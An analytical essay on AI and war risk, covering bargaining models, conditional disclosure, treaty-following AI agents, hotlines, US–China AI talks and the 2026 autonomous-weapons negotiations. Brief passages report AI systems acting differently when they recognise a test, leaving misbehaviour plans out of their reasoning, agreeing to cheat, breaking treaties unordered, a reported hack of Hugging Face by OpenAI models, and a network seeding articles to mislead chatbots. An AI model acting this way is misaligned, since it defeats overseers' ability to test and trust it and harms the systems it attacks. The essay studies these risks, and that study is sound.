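If the attacker can't tell which defender it faces, attacking in force is worth 0.5 to it on average, a minor attack 1.5 and staying away 1. So it makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. Suppose an AI knows the defender's strength, acts to help the defender and can prove whatever it reveals. When the defender is strong, the AI proves it and the attacker stays away. But the attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and attacks in force. The defender gets 3 when it is strong and −10 when it is weak, each half the time, for an average of −3.5.

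In another of their examples, the AI informs only the defender, whose payoff still falls from 3 to 2 because the attacker plans for a better-informed opponent. Both losses would disappear if the AI could commit in advance to revealing nothing. Mattsson and colleagues model attackers and defenders in general, not states, and they prove that such harm is possible but don't estimate how common it is. But a weak country could face the first problem if its stronger neighbours opened their arsenals to inspectors and it had to explain why it wouldn't do the same.

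Another of their results is relevant to Kreps's shared simulations. In a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, public advice that always lets the defender find its best strategy also lets an equally capable attacker find its own. Parts of war are contests of this kind, though war as a whole is not quite one, since both sides lose by fighting. A shared simulation of how a blockade might escalate could calm a crisis, but one detailed enough to find the gaps in B's air defences would help A to attack.

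### Revealing a secret only if the other side can't exploit it

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Clifton look for a way to reveal strength without also revealing weaknesses that an enemy will exploit. Their main example is a war over territory, which the following numbers illustrate.

States A and B are in a dispute over a prize worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A doesn't know whether B's army is weak, which would give A a 60% chance of winning, or strong, which would cut that chance to 30%. A thinks B is 80% likely to be weak. If A demands 70, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, so the demand is worth 60 to A on average (80% of 70, plus 20% of the 20 it would expect from war). Either kind of B would accept a demand for 40, but A would then get only 40. A therefore demands 70 and accepts a one-in-five risk of war.

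If B is strong, it could let A's inspectors see its army, and the two might then agree on 30 for A and 70 for B. But the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is B's weak point. If A launched a surprise attack there, B would lose 15 and A would gain 5. A would lose 10 by attacking the wrong site, so it will attack only if it knows which one is weak. B would end up with 55 after an inspection (70 minus 15) but expects 60 from war, so it keeps the inspectors out and the two countries fight.

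Conditional disclosure would work as follows:

1. Each government hands its decisions to a computer program, and each program can read the other.
2. The programs contain terms for every possible secret. For example, A gets 69 if B is weak and 30 if B is strong, and A leaves the weak point alone in either case.
3. B's program reveals the state of its army only if A's program is bound to those terms.
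4. If A's program is not bound to them, B's program reveals nothing and B is no worse off than before. If B's program won't reveal its secret, A's program goes back to demanding 70.

A weak B gets 31 instead of 30, a strong B gets 70 instead of 60, and A expects about 61 instead of 60, so everyone gains. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove more generally that such programs let rivals reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could expect if the others kept their secrets and did their best to punish it. That includes every outcome that avoids the waste of war. Fey and Ramsay had found that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when war would do little damage and either side can walk away. That result doesn't apply to conditional disclosure, because a weak state can't pretend to be strong and neither side can walk away once its program has committed it.

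Each program checks what the other would do before acting, and these checks could go on forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having the programs cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, so that the chain of checks always ends. This lets a cheat gain a little. If that probability is 1% and the most anyone could win is 100, cheating gains at most about 2.

The assumptions are demanding. Everything a program reveals must be true, its commitments must be binding, and both sides must start with the same view of how likely each secret is. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that no current AI system or human institution meets this standard.

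For governments to use the scheme, A would have to prove that the program it showed B is the one that will make its decisions. B would have to show its program without exposing the secrets stored in it. One suggestion is to put copies of both programs in a sealed computer, where they inspect each other and report only what their owners have agreed to share. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the computer erases everything. Programs that countries built separately would also have to be able to interpret each other's commitments.

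Even then, someone would have to inspect B's tanks, because software can prove what is in B's database but not that the tanks exist. A's generals would also have to obey the program after it had found B's weak point.

### AI that refuses to break a treaty

The last of those conditions is a commitment problem. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) suggests building the commitment into the AI agents that carry out a government's orders. These agents, which plan and act with little supervision, would follow their government's instructions unless doing so required breaking a particular treaty. The idea extends *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes agents that refuse to break human laws.

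In the simplest version, the agent reasons through each doubtful order in writing before it acts. It looks for treaty rules that the order might break, interprets them and, if necessary, consults related law or past rulings. It then estimates how likely the action is to violate the treaty. If the risk is higher than the treaty allows, the agent refuses and may suggest a lawful way to reach the same goal. States could use such agents to rule out, for example, cyberattacks on each other's power grids or support for a coup.

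Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that without some such limit, AI agents will make treaties harder to trust. A loyal but lawless agent might break a treaty to help its government without being ordered to. The victim could not tell whether the government had ordered the breach and would probably assume it had. Machines also lack the restraints on human officials, who sometimes refuse illegal orders, leak them to the press or fear prosecution. In experiments that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite, machines agreed to requests to cheat much more often than people did. *Law-Following AI 3*, an earlier blog post, similarly argues that if two countries agree not to race to AGI, AI systems willing to break the law make it harder for either country to promise credibly how it will behave once it has AGI.

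AI seems to be approaching the legal skill this would need. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, an international law contest for students. The arguments earned average to superior marks, some close to perfect, though the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity. It is harder to convince a rival that an agent will use this skill honestly.

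### How could a rival check, and who interprets the treaty?

The agent's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision, even though it is the obvious thing to inspect. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked AI models about unwritten international law. The models correctly described how a lawyer should find it, but further questioning revealed that they had done a general literature search that included reports from non-profit groups. Training can make this worse, because developers who penalise a model for openly planning to misbehave may teach it to leave the plan out of its reasoning.

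Maas and Olasunkanmi therefore consider a more practical test, in which both governments question the agent about many situations until they are satisfied with its answers, regardless of how it reaches them. People assess human judges in much the same way, by whether their rulings are consistent and free of bias. But an AI can behave differently when it recognises a test. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, also warn that test questions may not resemble real cases and may leak into training data.

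The rival would also have to confirm that the agent it tested is the one in use, and that no department has another agent without the same limits. Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that treaty-following AI would reduce the need for intrusive inspections. But inspectors may just need to examine a government's military software instead of its activities, and the software is at least as sensitive.

How quickly a rival would notice a violation depends on the promise. If A's agents stop delivering the money or technology that A owes B, B will know within days. If B's power grid fails, B may not be able to tell whether an AI was responsible or which country sent it. A ban on using AI to speed up AI research inside A's laboratories would be even harder to check.

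Interpretation is another likely source of trouble. By default, agents would apply the rules of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which base interpretation on the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose. Several readings may be defensible, and a government's lawyers usually pick one that favors that government. Governments would probably want their agents to do the same, so A's and B's agents might interpret the same treaty differently.

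The convention also tells interpreters to consider how the parties have applied the treaty since signing it, which gives states a reason to fake that record. A pro-Russian network called Pravda has published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots, and tests in 2025 found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. Similar articles about what a treaty allows could mislead the AI agents on both sides. Governments could limit their agents to an authenticated set of documents, write detailed rules of interpretation into the treaty, or name an arbitration body whose rulings every agent must follow. The treaty should also name the AI systems it covers, because an agent might otherwise conclude that it is exempt, since treaties bind only states.

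Treaty-following AI would be most useful against violations that a government hasn't ordered or wants to be able to deny. It would do less to restrain a government that has openly decided to break the treaty, because that government could retrain or replace its agents. If that took months and the rival could see it happening, the rival would have time to respond, but if it took an afternoon, the AI would make the promise little more reliable than a signed treaty alone.

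### When negotiating machines make clashing promises

Credible promises can also cause a war. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI agents dividing something they both want. Before they bargain, each can bind itself to a rule that the other can verify. For example, one might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if they disagree. The model assumes that every commitment is fully believable and that neither agent has private information. The agents can still make incompatible demands, such as 50% and 70%, and then fight.

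In the running example, where A has a 60% chance of winning and the bargaining range is 50–70, suppose A's agent commits to taking 65 and B's agent commits to taking 45. Either demand could succeed on its own, because B would rather accept the remaining 35 than fight a war worth 30 to it, and A would rather accept 55 than fight a war worth 50. But together the demands add up to 110, more than the 100 available. If neither agent can back down, the two countries fight for an expected 50 and 30.

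Each agent has a reason to commit early, because the other may then give way. An agent may also refuse to learn what its rival has committed to, to show that threats won't influence it. If both do this, they may discover that their commitments conflict only when it is too late. Human negotiators can usually find an excuse to back down, but these agents can't, which is why their promises are believable.

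DiGiovanni suggests that agents could set their demands separately from a rule for renegotiating if those demands clash. Each might commit to a 60–40 split in that case, as long as the other has made the same commitment. They would have to avoid a rule that divides the prize in proportion to the original demands, because each side would then demand more. They would also have to agree on the fallback split, and DiGiovanni and Clifton note that rivals can fail to coordinate even when several outcomes look fair.

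### A lottery, a simulation or a duel between machines

Rivals who can't agree on how to divide something could still agree on a method for deciding. The Greek historian Herodotus describes how Sparta and Argos, in the sixth century BC, agreed to settle a land dispute by having 300 men from each side fight while the rest of their armies went home. Two Argives and one Spartan survived. Both cities claimed victory, and their armies then fought a full battle.

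A simulated war would kill nobody, but the rivals would have to agree on the model and on the facts they put into it, which brings back the problem of distorted forecasts. They might also dispute the result. In Millennium Challenge, a large war game the American military held in 2002, the retired general who played the enemy sank much of the American fleet. The organisers then brought the ships back and restricted what he could do. Two hostile governments would have far more reason to argue over the rules than the two sides of an American exercise.

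To settle a dispute by lottery, rivals need to agree only on the odds. A contest between real machines, such as robot forces fighting in an empty desert, could also reveal whose machines are better without either side handing over its designs. But states might hold back their best weapons so the enemy can't learn how to beat them, and the side that wins in a desert may not be the side that would win in a city.

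All three methods work only if the loser accepts the result. Suppose A and B hold a lottery for the whole prize, with a 60% chance for A. If B loses, it has nothing, while a war would still be worth 30 to it (40% of 100, minus 10). B will fight unless fighting brings a further penalty of more than 30. If A loses, the penalty has to be more than 50. A simulated war doesn't change this, because losing it destroys none of the loser's real army. A duel between machines would weaken the loser only if it destroyed a large part of the loser's forces, and it would then be close to a real war.

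The penalty could come from an outside power or from a deposit that the loser would forfeit. Treaty-following AI might also help if the loser's army couldn't fight without it. But a smaller lottery would need no penalty. The two agents in the last example were stuck between 65 for A and 55 for A, and they could toss a coin to decide. If B loses, it keeps 35, which is more than the 30 it would expect from war. If A loses, it keeps 55, which is more than the 50 it would expect from war. Neither has a reason to fight afterwards, provided that the result doesn't make the winner strong enough to demand more later. This wouldn't work for a throne or a shrine that neither side will share, unless the winner could compensate the loser.

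## Do hotlines and bilateral talks keep crises from becoming wars?

Hotlines and regular talks can keep an accident or a misread signal from starting a war, but they can't stop a government that has decided to fight, and they fail if nobody answers. Unlike AI that follows treaties, they need no new technology, and the United States and the Soviet Union relied on them for much of the Cold War.

Hotlines and notice of military exercises are examples of what diplomats call confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons. In the running example, a hotline doesn't change the bargaining range, which is still 50–70, and A and B still disagree about who should get what. But suppose B's radar picks up a missile that A is only testing. B might think the war has already begun and fight back, even though there are deals it would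 prefer to fighting. A message from A over the hotline could correct the mistake.

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) judges the new US–China talks on AI by this modest standard. The talks would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement. This is also why rivals who would reject binding limits on weapons may still accept such talks.

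### The line between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. By the time they had drafted a reply, a tougher letter had arrived. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, so each side had a written text to translate and think about before answering.

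The hotline's first serious test was the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967. On the fourth day, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American spy ship, killing 34 of its crew. American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why. Soviet commanders who saw American warplanes heading for the war zone might otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

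Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel kept advancing into Syria, and Johnson moved the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The fighting stopped that day. The hotline made both the explanation and the threat clearer, but it is hard to say how much it helped keep the superpowers out of the war, since neither wanted to join.

A hotline also can't make anyone tell the truth. In 1979, President Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Soviet troops had just killed the head of the Afghan government, but Leonid Brezhnev replied that the government had invited them.

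Two later agreements are closer to what governments now want for AI. In 1971 the superpowers promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In 2013 the United States and Russia added a channel for cyber incidents. The Obama administration used it in 2016 to complain about Russian hacking before the presidential election, and Russia continued to deny responsibility. A government can usually deny a cyberattack, which is harder to do with a nuclear explosion, and it may be able to deny an attack by an AI system too.

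### Rules for warships

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft often harassed each other at close range. An American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in 1967, and in 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American carrier. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 prohibits simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and requires several days' notice of exercises that could endanger shipping. Senior officers from both navies meet every year to go through complaints.

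The US Navy counted more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s, but only about 40 in the year to June 1983. In October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war, about 150 American and Soviet vessels crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious collision.

This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the hotline, though it only compares incidents before and after the agreement. Relations were generally improving when the agreement was made, which could have reduced incidents anyway. But relations were terrible again by 1983 and there were still far fewer incidents, so the rules probably helped. They were also easy for both navies to accept, since both had sailors at risk and neither had to give up a ship or leave a sea.

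The agreement was much less useful when the danger came from policy. In 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. They did so because the governments disagreed about whether foreign warships could pass through those waters without permission, not because anyone misunderstood the situation.

### Calls that nobody answers

The United States and China have similar arrangements on paper. In 1998 they agreed on a hotline between their leaders and signed a maritime agreement under which their armed forces discuss safety at sea and in the air.

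On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China detained its 24 crew members. For hours, Chinese officials didn't take the American ambassador's calls. The crew went home 11 days later, after the ambassador signed a carefully worded letter expressing sorrow over the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

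In February 2023 the American military shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. Its defence ministry later blamed the United States for creating the wrong atmosphere to talk. The two militaries were already talking less. China had suspended meetings under the maritime agreement in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*.

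One common explanation for the silence is that Chinese officers can't speak until the party leadership has decided what happened and what to say about it. If so, better preparation would help, such as authorising a duty officer in advance to confirm basic facts. A less hopeful explanation is that China finds silence useful, in which case a better phone line wouldn't help. American ships and aircraft patrol close to China's coast, and a reliable way to contain accidents would make those patrols safer. China may prefer the Americans to worry about what happens if something goes wrong. Refusing a call also shows anger without using force.

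Neither crisis led to war, so an unanswered call need not be a disaster when both governments want to avoid fighting. The danger is greater if events move too fast for diplomats to find another way to communicate.

Military contacts have since recovered. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported that in November 2026 officers discussed crisis communication in Washington and maritime safety in Shanghai. The Chinese military commentator Song Zhongping told the newspaper that the two sides needed to keep refining their rules so that an unintended incident would not escalate. The 2022 suspension showed that these meetings can stop just when tension rises.

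### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They compared their views of the risks, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024).

The clearest written commitment came six months later, in the White House's summary of a November 2024 meeting between Xi Jinping and President Biden. The summary, which Lonergan quotes, records their agreement on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement is not a treaty, and it gives neither country a way to check the other's command system. It covers only the decision itself, not the radar analysis or intelligence reports that might lead a president to make it.

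In May 2026, Xi and President Trump discussed AI in Beijing. Most of what is known about the outcome comes from officials' remarks. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Two months later, the governments had announced few details (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

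The September 2026 agreement is more definite. Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. After Xi's state visit that week, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The fact sheet calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. Xinhua, China's official news agency, confirmed the dialogue and the channel in *Urgent* (2026).

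The written plans leave out most of what an incident channel needs. They include no starting date, no definition of an incident and no list of the information each side would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). In mid-November it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump's comments were not encouraging either. On the morning of the summit, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that America's guardrail was the Department of Justice (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

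In a speech that November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and described the channel as a way for either side to give prompt warning of a serious incident, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for better coordination on AI safety and for AI that "always remains under human control". It does not mention military AI. The same day, the two leaders and Russia signed a joint declaration that promises dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)).

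The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed on something much bigger. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* first quotes him as wanting humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the same interview, he said the agreement was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording might cover every shot an autonomous weapon fires. The second would allow a commander to send out a hundred armed drones and let them choose their own targets, because a person had launched the operation. Its reach also depends on who decides what counts as major.

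VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how it would work. Until China confirms the agreement in its own words, it is best treated as one official's account of a conversation.

It is unclear from public reporting up to early December whether the two sides held the exchange due by November, postponed it or called it off. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as the 27th, and three days earlier Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

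### Who is talking, and what they want from it

Bessent and He lead the AI dialogue, which began as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement helps because trade officials meet often and both countries' leaders care about what they achieve. But a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the AI talks too. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. After the May summit, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, had suggested that the governments discuss chips in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere.

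The officials who run a trade dialogue would also not be the ones who have to explain a military accident. Poe Zhao, who founded the publication Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that the most practical places to start are incident notification, AI agents that escape control, and misuse by hackers and other non-state groups. Experts have also discussed nuclear command and other military uses, but Zhao said these were not yet agreed government positions.

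Hotlines and bilateral talks are worth using for civilian incidents too. In summer 2026 OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Roytburg mentions. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing would have wanted to know quickly whether the American government was behind it. OpenAI would probably have known more than the White House, so a useful channel would also need rules on how quickly companies report such incidents to their own governments.

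The United States and China both have reasons to keep talking. Lonergan notes that each expects AI to improve its intelligence, targeting and command, but fears what could happen if AI influenced decisions about nuclear weapons. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen miscalculation and escalate conflicts. It also sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, written by an American and a Chinese author, proposes steps on acceptable uses of AI in national security, which suggests that experts from the two countries can at least discuss the subject together.

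Talks can also serve less friendly purposes. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, argued in July 2026 that dialogue lets the United States see where China's AI is heading, including vulnerabilities it might exploit. This is a sensible way to persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials good reason to say little.

### If a drone sinks the wrong ship

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. In one possible scenario, state A's autonomous drone is patrolling near an island that state B also claims. At two in the morning, it mistakes B's supply ship for a target in a planned exercise and sinks it, killing 40 people, though nobody in A's government ordered an attack.

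If the drone was out of radio contact, A might not know about the sinking until it hears from B or sees the news. Meanwhile, the captain of B's nearest warship has to decide within minutes whether more attacks are coming. A call between capitals would come too late, so A's local commander should send the first message directly to B's, on a frequency both already monitor.

A's defence ministry should then call B's, ideally within the hour, and A's leader should call next. No published US–China agreement on AI sets a deadline for such calls. On the first call, A should say only what it knows. It could admit that the drone was probably its own, state that nobody ordered an attack, offer help with the rescue and announce that all drones of that type are returning to base. If A blames a software fault and discovers hours later that someone hacked the drone, the correction will look like a lie.

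B then has to decide whether to believe the explanation.

| What A could offer | Why it might persuade B | Why B might still doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| An apology and help with the rescue | B no longer has to work out who fired | A deliberate attacker could offer the same |
| Grounding all similar drones | B can partly check this, and A gives up some military strength for a while | A could attack with other weapons |
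| The drone's video and targeting records | They may show the moment of the mistake | A holds the records and could alter them |
| A joint or neutral investigation | Experts could test the drone's software on the same images | It takes weeks, and A might hand over different software |
| Compensation | A accepts responsibility in public | A rich country may find it a cheap price for a successful attack |

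Suppose B initially sees a 30% chance that the sinking was deliberate. If it was, waiting would do B 40 more units of harm than hitting back at once, because further attacks would follow. If it was an accident, hitting back would do B 10 more units of harm than waiting, because it would start a needless war. The expected extra harm is therefore 12 from waiting (30% of 40) and 7 from hitting back (70% of 10), so B hits back.

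An apology alone doesn't change B's estimate that the sinking was deliberate if a deliberate attacker would be just as likely to apologize. But suppose A would ground its drones 90% of the time after an accident and only 30% of the time if it were planning more attacks. Once B sees the drones return to base, its estimate falls from 30% to 12.5%. B's expected loss is now 5 if it waits and 8.75 if it hits back, so it waits. A hotline helps here mainly because A can use it to tell B where to look before B acts.

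Records are the obvious proof, but sharing them would reveal how A's drones recognise targets, and B could use that knowledge to fool the drones in a war. If A withholds the records, B may take that as a sign of guilt. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet Union recovered the flight recorders and hid them for almost a decade.

A could make forgery harder by regularly sending a neutral country a digital fingerprint of each drone's records. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the records' contents, but it would stop matching if A changed them later. It wouldn't show that the records were accurate when the drone made them.

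B's existing beliefs about A may matter more than any of this. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. Iraq apologised and said the pilot had mistaken it for an Iranian ship. Iraq would not let American investigators question the pilot, but the United States accepted the explanation because it saw no reason for Iraq to want a war with America. A Chinese or American government that lost a ship near Taiwan would probably be much less forgiving.

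If autonomous weapons often make mistakes, a government that says one sank the ship by accident will be easier to believe, even if the government sank it on purpose.

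## Can treaties on AI and autonomous weapons be agreed and checked?

The governments that build the most advanced autonomous weapons have agreed to keep discussing limits on them but have not agreed to any. A treaty on large-scale AI training would be easier to check than one on autonomous weapons, because a huge data centre is harder to hide than a drone's software.

An arms treaty can prevent a war if it limits the capability each side fears. In the earlier example of a preventive war, B attacks because A's lead in AI will cut B's chance of winning from 40% to 10%. A treaty that kept A from gaining that lead would remove B's reason to attack now, even if the two states still disagreed about who should own the land.

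Inspections don't have to be perfect for this to work. Suppose A lets B have 40 of today's prize. If A keeps the treaty, B can later get up to 170 of the 400 then at stake, for a total of 210. If A cheats and gains the lead, B gets at most 90 in total. Attacking now is worth 190 to B, so B will wait if it thinks the chance of A cheating successfully is below one in six. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that A will try to cheat, inspectors would have to catch about two in three attempts, early enough for B to respond.

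### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Most talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons whose effects are indiscriminate or excessively cruel. Its members, now 128 states, began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. On 4 September 2026 their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, adopted a report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. The report sets out elements of a possible agreement but leaves open whether that agreement would be binding. An earlier draft, the group's *Rolling text* (2025), describes these weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

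The experts reached consensus partly by weakening the text. RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending it and removed a requirement that a person check AI-chosen targets before a strike.

In November a review conference had to decide what to do with the experts' work. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported several rival plans. Seven countries wanted to move faster than the conference's chair did.

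| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding treaty within a year |
| The conference's chair | Two years of negotiations on a binding protocol |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiations that left open whether the result would bind |
| United States | Five years of talks on a non-binding agreement |
| Russia | No public position beforehand, but it had resisted binding rules |

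The United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing humanitarian law is enough to govern autonomous weapons, because it already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) replies that the law doesn't deal adequately with weapons whose user may not know what they will hit, or when. A general duty to protect civilians also leaves each government to decide how much human control is enough. The three countries are developing these weapons and want fewer restrictions on them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

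CCW decisions require consensus, so any member can block them. On the first day of the conference, Russia prevented the adoption of an agenda by objecting to the European Union and campaign groups taking part as observers (The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*). *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes a similar objection Russia had raised two years earlier.

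A clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the important parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", though few seemed to know what that meant. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still told states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the conference president also confirmed that some delegations had objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

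Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* reports that diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks while the American delegation looked for a compromise. But The Guardian also listed Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

Under the final mandate, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. A News reports that the instrument will cover how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures, and that in 2028 the group will recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" that keeps a binding treaty possible.

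The 2021 mandate, in a report by the United Nations (2022), already used the word "elaborate", but only for "possible measures". The next mandate, reprinted by the United Nations (2025), called for "a set of elements of an instrument". The experts now have to write the instrument itself. This is a small step forward, but Russia or the United States can still reject the instrument.

Even a binding agreement of this kind might do little to discourage an attack. Rules about how armies use autonomous weapons don't limit how many they build. If robots have cut A's losses in a war from 10 to 2, requiring a person to approve each strike could leave those losses at 2. Such a rule would do more to prevent accidents, since someone looking at the screen might notice that the target is a supply ship. A limit on the number of robots would do more to reassure B, but none of the main proposals in Geneva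 included one.

### Treaties without the objectors

On 29 October, three weeks before the conference, the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted on the same question. The committee handles disarmament and includes every member state, none of which has a veto there. It called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions (Fakti.bg's *UN begins debate on “killer robots”*). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. China abstained, though The Guardian later listed it among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

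The vote doesn't oblige anyone to negotiate. A similar General Assembly resolution passed by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025). Most governments have kept their support. The United States, which has the most advanced military AI, was not among the three opponents in 2024 but has since moved into opposition.

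Supporters could make a treaty without the objectors. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes this as a choice between consensus and a strong instrument. In the expert group, Austria warned that a poor definition adopted just to reach agreement could damage the subject for decades. The United States answered that the group could have both quality and consensus.

The usual model is the landmine ban. After CCW talks in 1996 produced only partial restrictions, Canada invited willing governments to write a full ban outside the CCW. They finished it in less than a year, and 122 states signed in December 1997. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. States used a similar route to ban cluster munitions in 2008.

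The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania announced that they would leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A ban can save many civilian lives even if its members' most dangerous rival stays out, but members may leave just when they start to expect a war.

Consensus has occasionally produced a strong rule. The ICRC (2026) points to the CCW's ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted in 1995, before armies were using them widely. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because several armies already expect to depend on them, and fully autonomous drones have reportedly been used in Ukraine.

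Supporters could also use Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members, at least 65, call a negotiating conference open to every state. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 66 members ready to negotiate from the experts' text. That would be just enough to call the conference, but perhaps not enough to adopt a protocol there. Article 8 requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus, so an objector could claim a veto again.

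### The arms control "dead zone"

Governments that wanted a treaty on AI would still have to let their rivals check for cheating. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost identical, so inspectors would need access to code, training data and plans for using the systems. But AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so this access would expose many other secrets.

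Both conditions are necessary for the dead zone, and older technologies usually met only one of them at most.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian versions? | What would close inspection expose? |
|---|---|---|
| Warships and combat aircraft | Usually, even from a distance | Often unnecessary |
| Nuclear technology | Often not without going inside | Mainly the nuclear industry |
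| AI | Rarely | Much of the economy and the armed forces |

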